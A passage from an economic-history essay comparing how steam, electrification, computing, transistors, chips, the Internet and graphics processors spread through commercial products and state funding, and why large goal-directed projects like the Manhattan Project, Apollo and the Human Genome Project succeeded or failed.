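Bankers around J. P. Morgan helped pay for Edison's first big power station, on Pearl Street in Manhattan, which opened in 1882 and did not make a profit until 1884. Edison was therefore aiming well beyond the next sale, at a system to light whole cities. Supplying power to factories became part of the plan later.

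Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, brought out the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, and about 250 were running by late 1886. In 1888 he electrified the streetcars of Richmond, Virginia. His company lost money on the contract but could then sell the system to other cities. Streetcar companies wanted to replace their horses, which were expensive and fell ill, and within about 15 years electric cars had replaced horses on nearly all American lines.

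Homes and factories followed much more slowly. In 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, as David (1990) reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half.

### Why productivity waited for the small motor

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and friction took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shaft regardless of the order of the work, and if a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

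The first electric motors replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts. This was cleaner, and cheaper for a small workshop, but the layout stayed the same.

In the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", in which a separate motor turned a short shaft for each cluster of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. In 1893 a South Carolina textile mill chose General Electric's group-drive proposal, the most expensive bid, because the motors would produce less dirt and no sparks that could set fire to the lint. The usual saving in coal was 20 to 25 per cent, but this lowered total costs by less than one per cent because, as Devine points out, energy was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production.

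The larger gain came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. With no overhead shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere under the roof and build lighter, single-storey factories. The engineer F. B. Crocker, summing up manufacturers' reports in 1901, said that output often rose 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the old shafts.

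Yet most manufacturers waited until the 1920s. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take motors. Above all, manufacturers already had working factories, and few would scrap them early. Electricity was also expensive until large central stations with steam turbines brought the price down. Factories bought the current for 36 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909 and for 57 per cent in 1919.

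Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, grew by less than one per cent a year for about three decades before 1919 and by more than five per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

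Economists disagree about how much of this was due to electricity. David and Wright themselves attribute some of it to wages, which rose 50 to 70 per cent faster than prices in the decade to 1920, as mass immigration ended and employers had to use labour better. They also argue that the gains appeared in almost every industry at once, as one would expect if electricity caused them. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer agree that the gains were widespread but deny that electricity explains their breadth, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *What was 19th and early 20th century TFP?* (2016).

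The long delay is in dispute too. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties far from them. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, the industries that used a lot of power were already pulling ahead by 1900, and they had reorganised within about ten years. When the paper compared industries without regard to location, it found the familiar long delay. So in much of the country, expensive power may have been a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of reorganising factories. Both explanations could be true, but they differ on what would have sped up the change.

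North Carolina's cotton mills provide some evidence for both answers. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, found that 5 per cent of them used electricity in 1905 and 83 per cent in 1926, and that hydroelectric plants affected adoption only within about 30 kilometres. But corporate mills switched more readily than those owned by partnerships or individuals, probably because corporations could raise the money.

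Max More had made a similar point about software, where a buyer must reorganise before benefiting from the product. Some electricity companies bore part of the cost for their customers. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and install them free. In the same year the Southern Power Company began investing in cotton mills that would buy its current. Each company could afford to create its own customers because it would be selling them power for decades.

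### Help with a step, or a plan for the whole?

Three interventions might count against the many-products reading. The earliest is the Act of Parliament that extended Watt's patent in 1775. A patent normally lasted 14 years, so Watt's would have expired in 1783, but the Act extended it to 1800. The Act provided no money and required no particular result. It gave Boulton and Watt more time to charge for pumps. The extension helped with a single step and may have hindered the next, because the firm sued rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had built a two-cylinder engine, and Watt distrusted high pressure. After 1800 Cornish engineers took up high-pressure steam, and from 1811 they published each engine's coal consumption every month so that others could copy the best. It is hard to tell how much the patent delayed them, since reliable high-pressure engines also needed better boilers.

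Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, cite steam as a general-purpose technology that did not need military funding to get started. That is fair with regard to the buyers, but armies contributed by accident. The ironmaster John Wilkinson, who bored Watt's cylinders accurately enough to hold steam, had first developed his method for cannon.

Electricity supports the case for deliberate planning better than steam power does. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes described the people who built the grids as "system builders" who planned generators, wires, prices and customers together. The clearest example is Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company. He understood that a generator costs nearly the same whether it runs for four hours a day or twelve. If a kilowatt of capacity costs $20 a year, that adds about 1.4 cents to each kilowatt-hour at four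 hours a day and less than half a cent at twelve. So he sought customers who needed power at different times, such as streetcar companies and factories, and bought up small utilities. He used the cheaper power to win more customers.

Insull's project, like Count Zeppelin's airships, was a deliberate one that ordinary buyers paid for. Unlike the Count, Insull had something to sell at every stage. He planned the supply of electricity to a region, but thousands of manufacturers rearranged their own factories, which accounted for most of the gain in productivity. Insull could influence them only through the price of electricity.

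Governments mattered more to the grids than the American case suggests. David and Wright note that utilities could raise capital for regional networks partly because states took over regulation from town governments. In Britain, where small local suppliers dominated, Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build a national grid. This was a public project aimed at the whole system, and it had largely succeeded by the mid-1930s. By then, however, American companies had already shown that large networks were profitable.

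Only 10 per cent of American farms had electricity by 1930. Private companies had mostly left farms out because a mile of line costs much the same whether it serves three farms or a hundred houses. The federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money to farmers' cooperatives, and by the mid-1950s about nine farms in ten had power. The agency had a budget and a single stated goal, and it aimed to change rural life. But it began more than fifty years after the Pearl Street station opened, it used technology that private firms had already developed and sold in the cities, and the cooperatives repaid their loans out of farmers' bills. It resembles the solar subsidies, which also helped reach buyers who were priced out of the market, more than it resembles the Manhattan Project.

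### Two successes

Textbooks cover steam and electricity because they succeeded, so both cases are subject to survivorship bias. They show that a transformation can come from products whose buyers had no interest in it, and that people can make sound investments in each step without a business case for the whole, but they can't show how often this happens.

Short histories of steam power and electricity rarely mention the failures. Edison's lamps launched electrification in New York but stalled in London for most of a decade, although Britain had them, along with Brush's arc lights, at about the same time as America. Investors put money into dozens of British electric-light companies in 1882, and most soon failed. *The False Start* (2025) takes its title from this episode, which it dates to 1880–1888. An 1882 Act let local councils buy a company out after 21 years, a period Parliament extended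 to 42 years in 1888. Cheap gas also held electric lighting back, and historians disagree about whether gas or the Act did more damage.

Steam and electricity are also not independent pieces of evidence. Steam engines turned the dynamos at Pearl Street, steam turbines later made electricity cheap, and the first factory motors drove shafts that manufacturers had installed for steam engines. Unlike Newcomen's customers, electricity's early customers already owned machinery and paid for power.

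## Case histories: computers, the Internet and graphics chips

Ordinary buyers paid for most steam engines and electric motors, but both militaries and consumers paid for computing, sometimes buying the same component in the same year. A historian who looks at only one of these sources of money can credit nearly everything to the state or to the market.

### Computers for gunners and for offices

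During the Second World War, the US Army paid engineers at the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a machine to calculate the tables gunners used to aim. It cost about $750,000. The war ended before ENIAC was ready, and its first major job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, as Langlois recounts in *Computers and Semiconductors*. Operators had to rewire ENIAC for each new problem. Its designers and the mathematician John von Neumann then worked out how a computer could hold its instructions in memory, so one machine could do different jobs with different software. Their report circulated so widely that army lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable, which left any company free to use them.

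At least 19 government-funded projects produced computers between 1945 and 1955, according to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011). They ranged from a $95,000 machine at the University of California to MIT's Whirlwind, which cost $4 million to $5 million. Federal money also covered 59 per cent of the computer research at seven large companies from 1949 to 1959.

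Some of that money went to SAGE, a network of radars and computers that the Air Force built in the 1950s to defend against bombers. IBM supplied more than 50 large computers for it. The software was more advanced than anything universities were writing, so the RAND Corporation, a military research organisation, set up a division that trained hundreds of programmers. Air Force pay scales limited their salaries and the division encouraged them to move on, so their skills spread through the industry. IBM drew on its SAGE work when it built a reservation system for American Airlines.

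Offices bought computers to do their accounts. IBM sold 1,800 of its model 650, the most successful computer of the 1950s. When it was deciding whether to put the 650 into full production, it expected to sell only 250, including 50 to the federal government. The government's orders mattered because IBM so underestimated its private market. IBM also had decades of experience selling punched-card machines to offices, and the Pentagon had not paid for that experience. By 1966 the federal government had no more than 10 per cent of the computers installed in the country.

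### The transistor and the hearing aid

The transistor, a small switch and amplifier, came out of private research. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, worried in the 1930s that mechanical switches could not handle the growing number of calls. Its research arm, Bell Labs, began studying materials such as germanium and demonstrated a transistor in December 1947. The research took about a decade, with nothing to sell in the meantime. Telephone customers in effect paid for it through their bills, so AT&T funded the work without a government contract.

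*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) cites several studies that found no evidence that military demand led to the invention of the transistor. Bell Labs feared that the military would classify the transistor, so it told the military only a week before the public announcement. The company licensed the technology cheaply, partly because it was facing an antitrust suit. PBS's *Hearing Aid* adds that it charged hearing-aid makers nothing, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people.

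Hearing aids were the first commercial product to use transistors. Vacuum tubes, the older amplifiers, were bulky and drained batteries, and wearers would pay a lot for something small enough to hide. The first transistor model cost $229.50, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. *Hearing Aids and the History of Electronics Miniaturization* (Mills, 2011) reports that Norman Krim of the electronics firm Raytheon toured the main hearing-aid companies and came back after two weeks with $3 million in orders. Because of those orders, Raytheon became the first company to mass-produce the more reliable "junction" type of transistor. By 1954, 97 per cent of hearing aids used only transistors. The first American transistor radio went on sale that October for $49.95 and sold more than 100,000 units.

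Jack Kilby, who later built the first integrated circuit, also trained in the hearing-aid trade, designing circuits for a parts maker in Milwaukee. He began looking for better ways to seal early transistors because moisture ruined them.

So private customers were paying for the transistor's next step, but so was the military. By 1953 the Defense Department was funding trial production lines at five companies, including Raytheon. In the later 1950s it paid about twice as much per device as private customers did, and it wanted silicon transistors, which worked over a wider range of temperatures than germanium ones. Government purchases rose from 38 per cent of American semiconductor sales in 1955 to 48 per cent in 1960. Mills wrote partly to correct histories that leave out hearing-aid wearers, but a history that left out the Pentagon would be just as one-sided.

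### Chips for missiles

By the late 1950s, military equipment contained so many separate parts that the connections between them kept failing. Each service tried a different solution. The Navy had spent $5 million on an automated assembly method called Tinkertoy, the Army spent $26 million on stacked modules, and the Air Force backed "molecular electronics", an attempt to make a single block of material function as a whole circuit.

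None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit, or chip, which puts a whole circuit of ordinary components on one piece of semiconductor. Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in 1958, without government funding but knowing that the military was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild, another semiconductor company, then found a way to manufacture chips in flat layers. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract after Kilby's demonstration. General Bernard Schriever nevertheless credited the chip's birth partly to "wise policy direction" by the Defense Department in his foreword to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command booklet from about 1965.

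The Pentagon has a much better claim to credit as a customer. Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the parts they replaced. IBM, the biggest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against them for its new System/360 computers. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. Slomovic reproduces a table of the sales that followed, which readers can use to calculate private purchases.

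| Year | All US chip sales ($ million) | Bought by the government | Bought by others | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The first three government figures are estimates, and another series that Mowery reproduces puts the 1965 share at 55 per cent. Both series start at 100 per cent and fall quickly. By 1978 the share was 10 per cent.

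Apollo was a famous customer for early chips, but its share of purchases was modest. Computer History Museum's *1962* reports that Apollo's computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. The government bought $111 million of chips from 1962 to 1965. By 1965, the Minuteman II missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user.

Early government orders probably made chips much cheaper. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of total output cut the cost of early semiconductors by 20 to 30 per cent. From 1962 to 1964, private buyers took about $7 million of the $61 million of chips sold, roughly a ninth. If they had been the only customers, total output would have been about three doublings smaller, and at that rate each chip would have cost two to three times as much. This rough estimate may be too high. Military chips probably cost more than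 others, so the government's share of the number of chips was smaller than its share of the money, and costs may also fall with time as well as with output, as the solar figures suggest. But some private buyers would not have bought at double the price, which would have raised costs further.

Government orders also gave young companies cash before they delivered, through progress payments. The military required a second manufacturer for each chip, so companies had to share designs and production methods with rivals. It also bought from new firms, which made 63 per cent of the semiconductor industry's sales in 1959 but received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts in the field. The research money went mainly to established vacuum-tube companies, most of which lost the market.

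### A calculator, a kit and a spreadsheet

The microprocessor, a computer's central processor on one chip, began as a part for a calculator. In 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel, then a year-old maker of memory chips, to produce about a dozen specialised chips for a desktop calculator. Intel had few designers to spare, and its engineer Ted Hoff proposed a single general-purpose processor that would do the arithmetic by running a stored program. Federico Faggin led the detailed design of this chip, the 4004, with Busicom's Masatoshi Shima. It had about 2,300 transistors.

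Busicom paid $60,000 towards the design of the 4004 and held exclusive rights to it. When calculator prices fell and Busicom wanted cheaper chips, Intel lowered its price in return for permission to sell the 4004 to other customers. Intel began advertising the chip in November 1971. In Bresnahan's terms, calculators were the modest, obvious use that funded the development of a technology whose valuable uses were still unknown.

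Hobbyists were the next buyers. The Altair, a computer kit for under $400, appeared in January 1975 with a later Intel processor. Its owners had to find their own uses for it, and many simply enjoyed building it. The Apple II of 1977 came ready to use, but it had no obvious purpose in an office until October 1979, when Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers. Bricklin had the idea as a business student, when he was tired of recalculating whole tables by hand whenever one number changed. VisiCalc cost about $100, and managers bought computers costing $2,000 or more to run it.

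There is little state money in this chain, but there is some. Bill Gates and Paul Allen used a Harvard computer that Darpa had paid for to write the programming language they sold to Altair owners. The economist Robert Gordon therefore exaggerated when he said that government "had nothing to do with" Gates, a remark quoted in The New York Review of Books. But nobody at Darpa intended to help them, so the Harvard computer is weak evidence of a deliberate policy.

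### A network for sharing computers

ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, was a state project from the beginning. Arpa, as Darpa was then called, set it up in 1969 so that the researchers it funded could share computers, which were expensive. Each university wanted its own. Robert Taylor, who ran Arpa's computing office, had three terminals in the Pentagon for three distant computers that could not communicate with one another. In the early 1960s Paul Baran of RAND had designed a network to survive a nuclear war, but that was not ARPANET's purpose, despite a popular story.

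The researchers soon preferred to use the network to write to each other. By 1973 electronic mail, which had not been part of the plan, made up about three-quarters of the traffic. A few people at Arpa had grander aims, though their budget was for linking research computers. In 1963 J. C. R. Licklider, who headed the same office before Taylor, wrote to colleagues as members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network". In 1968 he and Taylor predicted that people would soon communicate better through a machine than face to face.

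In the early 1970s Arpa tried to interest AT&T, the obvious private owner, in taking over the state-built ARPANET, but the company declined. Telenet, a commercial network that also sent data in small packets, opened in 1975 with ARPANET's former manager as its president. Businesses would pay to reach a particular distant computer, but few would yet pay for an open network on which any computer could reach any other.

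The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds university research, paid for the next stage. Its network, NSFNET, connected campuses across the country from 1986 and had cost about $200 million by 1995. IBM and the telephone company MCI helped run the backbone, the main long-distance lines, and contributed some of their own resources. Many of the connected computers ran Joy's Berkeley Unix, which included the Internet's communication rules.

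The National Science Foundation banned traffic on its backbone that did not support research or education. Companies that wanted to use the Internet for business had to find another carrier, such as the new firms UUNET and PSINet. The foundation wanted this. It sponsored discussions of privatisation from 1988, and in April 1995 it closed its backbone and left long-distance traffic to commercial carriers.

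Shane Greenstein's *How the Internet Became Commercial* (2015) follows the handover and emphasises how much of the later invention came from firms at the edges of the industry, without anyone choosing among them. Small companies that already sold dial-up bulletin boards could add Internet access by buying extra equipment. Their customers already had telephone lines and, thanks partly to the spreadsheet, computers. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory in Geneva, to help physicists find each other's documents.

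The US government funded the Internet for about 25 years before ordinary customers paid for much of it. For most of that time, the government was paying for a research tool. In the last few years of that period, the National Science Foundation was also deliberately creating a market. It planned the handover to private companies, but not what people later did with the Internet.

### Chips for games

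A computer game has to work out the colour of every dot on the screen many times a second. The calculations are simple and mostly independent, so a chip with many small processors can do many of them at the same time. Nvidia, founded in 1993, made such chips for people who played games on personal computers. In 1999 it began calling them graphics processing units.

Training a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, also requires a lot of simple arithmetic that can run in parallel. Nvidia did not design its first chips for this. In the early 2000s scientists had to disguise their calculations as pictures to run them on graphics cards. Nvidia hired one of these scientists, Ian Buck, and in 2007 released CUDA, software that let people program the cards directly. It hoped to sell to scientists and engineers in general. Nvidia put the extra circuitry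 that CUDA needed into its ordinary gaming cards too, so gamers helped pay for something few of them used.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. Nvidia then began to target AI, releasing a software library for neural networks in 2014 and a chip with circuits designed for them in 2017. Games remained its largest business until 2020, when quarterly revenue from data centres first exceeded revenue from games.

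*Deep learning, deep change* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) uses graphics chips as an example of how a general-purpose technology leads to further inventions. Cheap chips made video games possible, games created demand for graphics chips, and other industries then found uses for those. Graphics chips are also about as pure a case as any in computing of a transformative technology that came from many commercial products. Nvidia's customers wanted better-looking games, and the company had no plan for AI in its first 19 years.

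Some of the earlier work had public funding. Darpa's programme on denser chips, begun in the late 1970s, paid for research at Stanford on a chip for drawing three-dimensional images. The chip's inventor, Jim Clark, went on to found the graphics company Silicon Graphics. In an anniversary publication, Darpa (2018) credits a type of processor from the same programme with improvements in graphics hardware of 55 per cent a year, but the agency has an interest in claiming credit, and gamers contributed at least as much. Canadian public grants supported Hinton's research on neural networks through years when few companies were interested in them. The state therefore helped to pay for neural networks and gamers helped to pay for graphics chips, but no one was directing the two efforts towards each other.

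### Did the state make them possible?

The economist Vernon Ruttan argued in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) that military research and purchasing had been a major source of general-purpose technologies, including computers and the Internet. He thought that without the military, computers would have come later and nuclear power might not have come at all.

Mariana Mazzucato's *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) makes the stronger claim that government agencies choose directions for technology and take risks that private investors avoid. Its best-known chapter traces the technologies in the iPhone to public funding. Critics sometimes overstate her argument, but Nintil's critical *Thoughts on Mariana Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* acknowledges that she does not argue that the state invented the phone.

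Mazzucato's favourite example is Darpa. Its admirers, including Bonvillian (2019) in *The Connected Science Model for Innovation*, trace its method to wartime laboratories. Those laboratories gave one team a stated challenge, such as radar, and kept the scientists in contact with the people who built prototypes and put them into production. After the war the government mostly funded basic research and left others to develop the results. Darpa, founded in 1958, kept more of the wartime approach. Its programme managers, who usually serve for a few years, choose a problem and fund several outside groups to work on it. They do not run the groups' laboratories, but they can stop paying the groups that fail.

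Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, objects that funding something that later proves useful is different from planning it. Evidence that the state picks winners has to include evidence that officials intended the result, and nobody at Arpa envisaged the commercial Internet. Mingardi adds that public spending in rich democracies rose during the twentieth century from about 10 per cent of output to more than 40 per cent, so some of it was bound to be connected with successful inventions. He quotes the historian Price Fishback, who thought military money was sufficient for the early Internet technologies but arguably not necessary.

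Mingardi and the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey later wrote *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), which attributes modern innovation to "the liberal idea and its emancipation of human creativity", as quoted in a review by AIER, the book's publisher. According to the IMF's *Economics Agitator* (2020), Mazzucato denies that she favours central planning and says public agencies have funded risky foundational work.

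The chip purchases are awkward for both sides. The argument that a big spender is bound to succeed somewhere is a weak explanation for 1963, when the government bought 94 per cent of all chips, choosing an unproven technology that IBM had turned down. But Mazzucato's argument depends on officials having chosen the direction, and the armed services had put their research money into three other approaches. They wanted reliable missiles and changed course when a private company showed them something better. Their purchases sped up a transformation they were not aiming at, which fits Ruttan's claim well.

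Whether the government's purchases filled a gap depends on what private buyers would have done without them. Chips were on sale from 1961, so strictly there was no gap, but too few ordinary customers would buy them at the early price. The government made up the shortfall because every ounce counted in a missile, which made a chip worth $20 or $30 to it. Slomovic considers the possibility that the industry would have arisen anyway and that the government at best sped it up by a few years. Telephone exchanges would probably have used transistors, and large computers would eventually have needed something like the chip. Private purchases rose from $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968, which suggests strong private demand at a lower price but doesn't show how long companies would have taken to reach that price alone.

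The state's influence shrank along with its share of the market. Around 1960, the Defense Department required the computers it bought to support the business programming language COBOL, and it was a large enough customer to make COBOL a standard. In the 1980s it tried to do the same with Ada, which commercial programmers mostly ignored.

It also started a programme in 1980 to develop very fast chips for weapons, because military chips had fallen behind commercial ones. The programme was supposed to take six years and cost a little over $200 million, but it took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery concludes that it failed to meet its objectives. Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) is more favourable, crediting it with pushing chipmakers towards long-term research, though without major technical advances. Intel had refused to take part,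 partly because it feared security rules would stop it from selling the results. In 1989 it released a processor for personal computers with more than a million transistors.

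## Case histories: large projects with one stated goal

The Pentagon's fast-chip programme had a budget, a deadline and one main customer, but fell short of its goal. Five other programmes provide a fuller test of deliberate projects: the Manhattan Project, wartime penicillin, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and Japan's Fifth Generation computers. Four of the five reached their goals, but survivorship bias makes this a poor guide to how often such projects succeed.

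### The atomic bomb

Physicists discovered at the end of 1938 that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy, and they soon saw that a chain of such splits might make a bomb. In 1942 the United States set out to build one before Germany could. That December, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction, and President Roosevelt gave the project final approval. The physics was sound, but nobody had produced more than tiny amounts of the material a bomb needed.

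Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on making uranium and plutonium for the bomb. The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and 21 per cent to the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, took 4 per cent. Nobody knew the best way to separate bomb-grade uranium, so the Army built plants for three methods and made plutonium as well. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, put the project's cost at about $27 billion in today's money.

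The original estimate for the Manhattan Project, covering 1942 to 1944, was $148 million. The Congressional Research Service puts the total to 1946 at $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. This funding helped when Los Alamos found in 1944 that its simplest bomb design would not work with Hanford's plutonium. The laboratory reorganised around a harder design, which it tested successfully in July 1945.

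### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould in a London laboratory was killing bacteria. His assistants could not purify the substance, penicillin, and for ten years laboratories used it mainly to sort bacteria. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began serious work on it at Oxford in 1939. By the spring of 1941 they had treated five patients who were almost certain to die, and three survived, according to Jain's *A Case Study in Scientific Coordination*. Another was recovering when the supply ran out. Making one gram of the powder took 300 glass flasks, so doctors could not get enough of the drug, though they had good reason to believe it worked.

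Britain's chemical industry was busy with the war, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to America that summer. Staff at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mould corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling maize. They were trying the liquor in nearly all their fermentation work to find a use for it. They also found a more productive strain on a mouldy cantaloupe from a Peoria market.

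The US government's Committee on Medical Research, set up in 1941 to organise medical work for the war, urged drug companies to join in. According to Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, four of them (Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle) paid for their own research and turned down government contracts, perhaps because they disliked the patent terms. The committee passed information between them, ran clinical trials and spent about 8 per cent of its budget on buying penicillin to test. Pfizer already knew how to grow moulds in bulk from twenty years of making citric acid by fermentation, and it worked out how to grow penicillin throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface of a dish.

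In 1943 the War Production Board took charge of increasing penicillin output. It considered more than 175 companies, chose 21, gave them priority for scarce building materials and decided who received every dose. Jain puts the cost of the plants at $20 million, or about $380 million at the conversion rate used in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025). No single figure covers the whole effort. In an oral history at Columbia University, the medical campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that Florey spoke of more than $8 million of federal money, plus company funds.

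The average patient needed about a million units of penicillin. American plants made 60 million units in May 1943, enough for 60 people, and about 647 billion in June 1945, enough for nearly 650,000. Treating one person cost about $200 in 1943 and less than $1 in 1949, at the prices in the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. The Allies had enough for their severe casualties on D-Day in June 1944, and American pharmacies began selling it to the public in March 1945.

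### The Moon

In April 1961, the month the Soviet Union put the first person in orbit, President Kennedy asked NASA whether it could beat the Soviets to the Moon and back. NASA could answer quickly because it had been studying a landing since 1959. The physics had been settled for centuries, and rockets already reached orbit. But nobody knew whether two spacecraft could meet and dock in space, or how astronauts would cope with a week of weightlessness, so NASA spent $1.3 billion on the Gemini flights to find out.

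Apollo itself cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Planetary Society includes $5.2 billion for buildings, salaries and overheads, and adjusts for inflation with an index of aerospace prices. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, calculates that spending the same share of national output on the whole lunar effort would have cost $702 billion in 2019.

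Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing in July 1969. The programme had the money when the engineering was hardest, as few later NASA programmes did.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the order of the three billion chemical letters in human DNA. The US government led it, with partners in Britain and other countries, and expected to spend $3 billion over 15 years. The project finished two years early, in 2003, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper on how to recognise when a large project could succeed, Levin and Maas (2020) put the cost at $400 million a year in 2020 dollars, which comes to about $5.2 billion in total.

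When the Human Genome Project began, Frederick Sanger had already published a reliable method of reading DNA, in 1977, and the company Applied Biosystems had sold machines that automated it since 1987. Nobody knew whether the method could be made cheap enough to read all three billion letters of the human genome. The project set an accuracy standard of no more than one wrong letter in 10,000, and other laboratories could check whether it was met. The project left out about 8 per cent of the genome, which its machines could not read, and researchers did not fill in that part until 2022.

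Celera, a private company founded in 1998, also tried to sequence the human genome and planned to sell access to its version. It announced a draft jointly with the public project in 2000. But the public project gave its data away, and few customers would pay for something so similar to what they could get free.

### The Fifth Generation

Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and gave it ten years. The aim was a new kind of computer that would reason with stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. Its designers expected to achieve this by running logic programs on many processors at once. A logic program is a set of statements, and the machine deduces what follows from them. The ministry spent roughly $400 million, about $1 billion in today's money. Computer makers lent engineers but put in little money of their own.

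The project built the machines, and the largest could make more than 100 million deductions a second, within the range of the original target. But they did not understand speech or translate well, because nobody knew how to write down everything a person needs to know to do those things. Ordinary processors also improved so fast that specialised machines lost their speed advantage. In 1992 the ministry gave the software away, and few people used it.

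Darpa started its own ten-year programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, in 1983, partly in response to the Japanese one. It spent about $100 million a year in pursuit of something like human-level machine intelligence, and Levin and Maas describe it as premature. The two programmes had similar aims, and both failed.

### What separated success from failure

The table adds a sixth case, an attempt to make penicillin chemically instead of from mould. The American wartime committee thought this was the surer route to mass production and gave it more research money than the mould method.

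| Project | Had the key idea worked on a small scale? | Could outsiders check the result? | Did one buyer want it at almost any price? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes, within the first year | Yes | Yes | Delivered in 1945 |
| Penicillin from mould | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delivered by 1944 |
| Synthetic penicillin | No | Yes | Yes | Not delivered during the war |
| Moon landing | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Delivered in 1969 |
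| Human genome | Yes | Yes | No | Delivered in 2003 |
| Fifth Generation | No | Only the speed of the machines | No | Missed its main goal |

The two penicillin programmes had the same funder and were equally urgent. In one, the committee funded nine companies, two universities and a government laboratory to work out penicillin's structure and synthesise it. Chemists did not establish the structure until 1945, by which time fermentation tanks were already producing plenty of penicillin. In the 1950s the work helped chemists to make improved penicillins.

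The committee's other work followed a similar pattern. It spent more than a fifth of its budget on malaria, and its researchers identified or made over 14,000 compounds, but the Army adopted atabrine, a German drug from before the war. Work on the influenza vaccine went much faster. Scientists had already isolated the virus and learned to grow it, and the Army had 10 million doses within two years. Anthrax researchers had little pre-war science to draw on and fell short. Soldiers needed the results of all these projects, so demand alone cannot explain why some worked.

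Checkable results mattered because they let people see when to change their approach. A bomb test shows whether the design works, and a patient with blood poisoning usually lives or dies within days. The Fifth Generation project had a target for deductions per second, but this was a poor measure of whether a machine understood anything.

A large project seems to need a buyer who doesn't mind the price mainly when its cost estimate turns out badly wrong. The atomic bomb project would have been cancelled at many points under an ordinary budget. The Human Genome Project never needed unlimited funding because its costs stayed close to plan, which was possible because so much of the work was repetitive.

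### Knowing when a project could work

These conditions are easy to see afterwards, but Levin and Maas ask how anyone could recognise them beforehand. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as people in every kind of thinking, but most of their argument would apply to any technology.

They call a technology "on the runway" when the main theoretical discoveries have been made and a very large engineering effort could finish the job within a few years. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national output on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. The problem lacked what they call "surface area", the extent to which a problem can be split into parts that many people can work on at once.

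Levin and Maas propose six signs that a problem's surface area is growing. The examples from the five programmes are additions to their list.

| Sign | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
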